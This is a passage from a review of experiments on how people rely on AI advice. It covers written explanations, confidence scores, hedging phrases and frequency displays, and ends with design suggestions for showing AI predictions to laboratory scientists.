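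A 2022 meta-analysis, also led by Schemmer, found that explanations in the form of features or rules often improve decisions no more than showing the AI's answer alone. It predates the fluent rationales that language models now write, but these seem to have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on the right ones than on the wrong ones. Adding written explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so accuracy did not improve.

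*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that an overall score for appropriate reliance can hide whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the gain must have come from cases where the AI was right. Explanations that use similar cases as examples may make people less likely to reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), they lowered rejection of wrong advice by somewhere between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation, though they raised acceptance of right advice compared with explanations that list features.

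### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations can help people catch mistakes in some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions. In the puzzles, people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The first 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

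In a second puzzle experiment, with 100 people, those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The LSAT experiment had 80 participants, also in groups of 20, and the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

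| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, a combination that earlier experiments had failed to produce. The expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal's study, helped much less. The improvement in accuracy is large, but the groups were small. The finding on corrected mistakes is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for the two results, and one set may be a copying error.

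A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge the explanation. A reader can compare each step with the passage and notice one that doesn't follow. Checking a description of shapes means going back to the grid and solving much of the puzzle again. If this is correct, a rationale should help a chemist most when it is a derivation or a reading of data on her screen, and least when it concerns something nobody has measured, such as the thickness of fibres in a film that doesn't exist yet.

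Expert trivia players also seemed to benefit from explanations they could check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing the better of the two AI teammates on every question would have given 77.6%, though nobody could do that in practice.

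When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. Gor and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, since nobody assigned explanations with and without clues at random. An AI system may cite clues more often on easier questions, or when it is right. Players also judged explanations partly by appearance, tending to trust those that contained quotations or shared many words with the question. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Citing evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both players' trust and correct answers.

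### When an explanation replaces checking

Readers who could check the evidence may read the AI's explanation instead. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 online workers eight claims to fact-check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents the AI had used, which participants could open on the same screen. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

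Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other information. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The experiment shows that people will look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In earlier studies that linked to sources on other sites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. Since everyone in this experiment had the documents, it can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

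Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a scheduling assistant on 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. The assistant suggested six changes to a schedule, with or without short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". Staff liked the reasons but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.50 of 6) as without (4.44). Their confidence was also about the same, at 5.75 with reasons and 5.69 without on a seven-point scale. Eye tracking showed that they spent 64% of their time looking at the schedule itself when the reasons were present, compared with 71% when they were absent.

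Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance. The researchers also counted how many suggestions people accepted, not how many they were right to accept, so the study doesn't measure appropriate reliance.

### What readers infer about confidence

People also infer how sure a model is from the way it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

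The models' internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the models' real accuracy than the internal scores were. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

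In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations, most of them around 60 to 120 words, and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

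The phrases had a strong effect in the intended direction. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to find the right answer even when they suspected that the model was wrong. A chemist with the same suspicion can at least run an experiment.

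How much hedging helps depends partly on which answers are hedged. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see what it does. With the AI's usual messages, which often just repeated the instruction, people accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't distinguish them from right ones. The researchers then changed the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and to express doubt on turns they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

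In a real system, hedges must be placed without knowing which moves are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed them according to the model's own uncertainty, which detected errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. They conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. However, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) that when an AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often but were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

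Confidence scores influence people in much the same way. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan applications and found that seeing a high confidence score made them follow the AI more and think less hard. This is reasonable if the score is informative. In the trivia tournament, teams that chose an answer because of its confidence score were right only 52.3% of the time, although they did so too rarely for a precise estimate. The AI systems came from different developers, and a score of 90% did not mean the same thing across systems.

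An informative score may still fail to improve decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and others in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more than low-confidence ones. Their decisions got no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score is most useful when the reader has another way to find the answer.

### Percentages, words and frequencies

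Climate scientists have long expressed uncertainty in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each of its likelihood terms a fixed meaning.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
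| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. People took terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones, and the pattern was similar across 17 languages.

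A language model's "probably" is harder to interpret, because no table defines it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, cite earlier evidence that different readers assign different probabilities to the same phrase. If half of a phrase's readers take it to mean 60% and half 90%, the average of 75% matches neither group's reading. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, and use these spreads to reword answers so that the hedges fit the model's corrected confidence. Their method improved calibration in tests, but language models stood in for human readers, so it is not yet known whether people would read the new phrases as intended.

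Percentages avoid this ambiguity, but people still have to decide how high a score must be before they trust it. Among the participants in Bansal's study who mentioned using the confidence score, about a quarter had set their own cut-off above which they trusted the AI. The average cut-off was 83% for beer reviews and 90% for the LSAT, and one was as low as 65%. People may therefore turn percentages into bands of their own. Ready-made bands, like AlphaFold's colours, give everyone the same cut-offs, but nearly identical scores on either side of a boundary end up in different bands.

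Even professionals can find ranges on a chart hard to read. Rollwagen and colleagues' assistant drew a shaded band around its forecasts, with a button explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty. Staff scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at finding the days that needed action, but only 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of patients' needs and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain forecast of staff absences. The band lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, without a clear change in how well they did the tasks.

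A frequency, such as "8 out of 10 similar cases", has the advantage of specifying which cases the number describes. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening study by Cao and others, in which showing a model's uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on it and made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their own view. This result is promising but comes from one study of one task. No experiment described here compares percentages, words, frequencies and bands on the same scientific predictions.

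### Whether the findings apply to scientists

Most of these participants were laypeople paid small amounts to do tasks outside their expertise. In Steyvers's experiments, people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, about as often as the model. They could judge an explanation only by how it sounded. A chemist reading about her own polymers can judge the chemistry, so length and fluency should influence her less. But she has the most to gain from suggestions that go beyond what she knows, and in judging those she is closer to the lay participants. Even the experts in the SciPredict test, described earlier, predicted only about 20% of experimental results correctly.

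Professionals can accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice even when they see calibrated confidence scores. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI whose confidence scores were perfectly calibrated. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected correct advice more often, turning down 68% of correct diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

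Srinivasan and Thomason reduced these errors with a system that argued for its diagnosis when the user's trust was low and against it when trust was high. Across their experiments with doctors and laypeople, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. The results suggest that arguments against an AI's suggestion can be as useful as arguments for it. However, the system needed users to keep reporting their trust, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour alone.

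Expertise may even strengthen people's bias towards AI answers that match their own. When a trivia team's first answer was wrong, and one of its two AI teammates gave the same answer while the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that the strongest teams were particularly prone to this. A scientist with a favourite hypothesis is in much the same position when a model's answer supports it, especially if she mentioned the hypothesis in her question.

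The shaded forecasts may cause scientists less trouble than they caused ward managers, because many scientists use error bars every day. The findings on feedback are harder to apply to scientists. The doctors learned the answer within seconds, but a chemist may wait weeks for a result and never test the suggestions she rejects. She will therefore learn more slowly when to trust the system and will rarely find out that she rejected good advice. These are reasonable inferences, but only experiments with working chemists and biologists can test them.

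### What to display

A confidence score needs a label that shows whether it applies to the next result, a general claim or the rationale. This ambiguity didn't arise in most of the experiments because each question had a single answer, so the case for a label is based more on reasoning than on data. The IPCC makes a similar distinction, with one scale for the likelihood of an outcome and another for confidence in a finding. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees.

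The display should show the system's past accuracy at a given score next to the score itself. For example, it could report that 31 of 50 earlier suggestions with scores between 75% and 85% had worked. Readers can use this record to correct for an overconfident score without knowing statistics, and they can tell from the number of cases how rough the figure is. With 31 successes in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. The record should come from similar materials.

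Some evidence suggests that people use such records well. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance more than the model's stated confidence did. In the trivia tournament, teams also got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The hospital study is less clear. When staff also saw how earlier forecasts had turned out, they found more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, but did no better on the other question about uncertainty. They always saw this version last, so practice may explain the improvement.

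The evidence for a suggestion should be on the same screen, because people open documents that are one click away but seldom follow links to other sites. For the polymer film, the screen should show the measurements behind the recommendation, including any that count against it. The rationale should be short and refer to particular measurements so that the chemist can check it. A page of argument would make her more confident without informing her better. Quotations should link to their sources, since the trivia players trusted quotations simply because they were quotations.

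The software could also ask for the chemist's own prediction before it shows the advice. Warren and colleagues describe this as a way to make people think about the evidence for themselves. It would also give the laboratory the records it needs to calculate the two reliance scores for its own staff. Collecting enough records would take time, because only disagreements count, and the example with 100 films had just 30.
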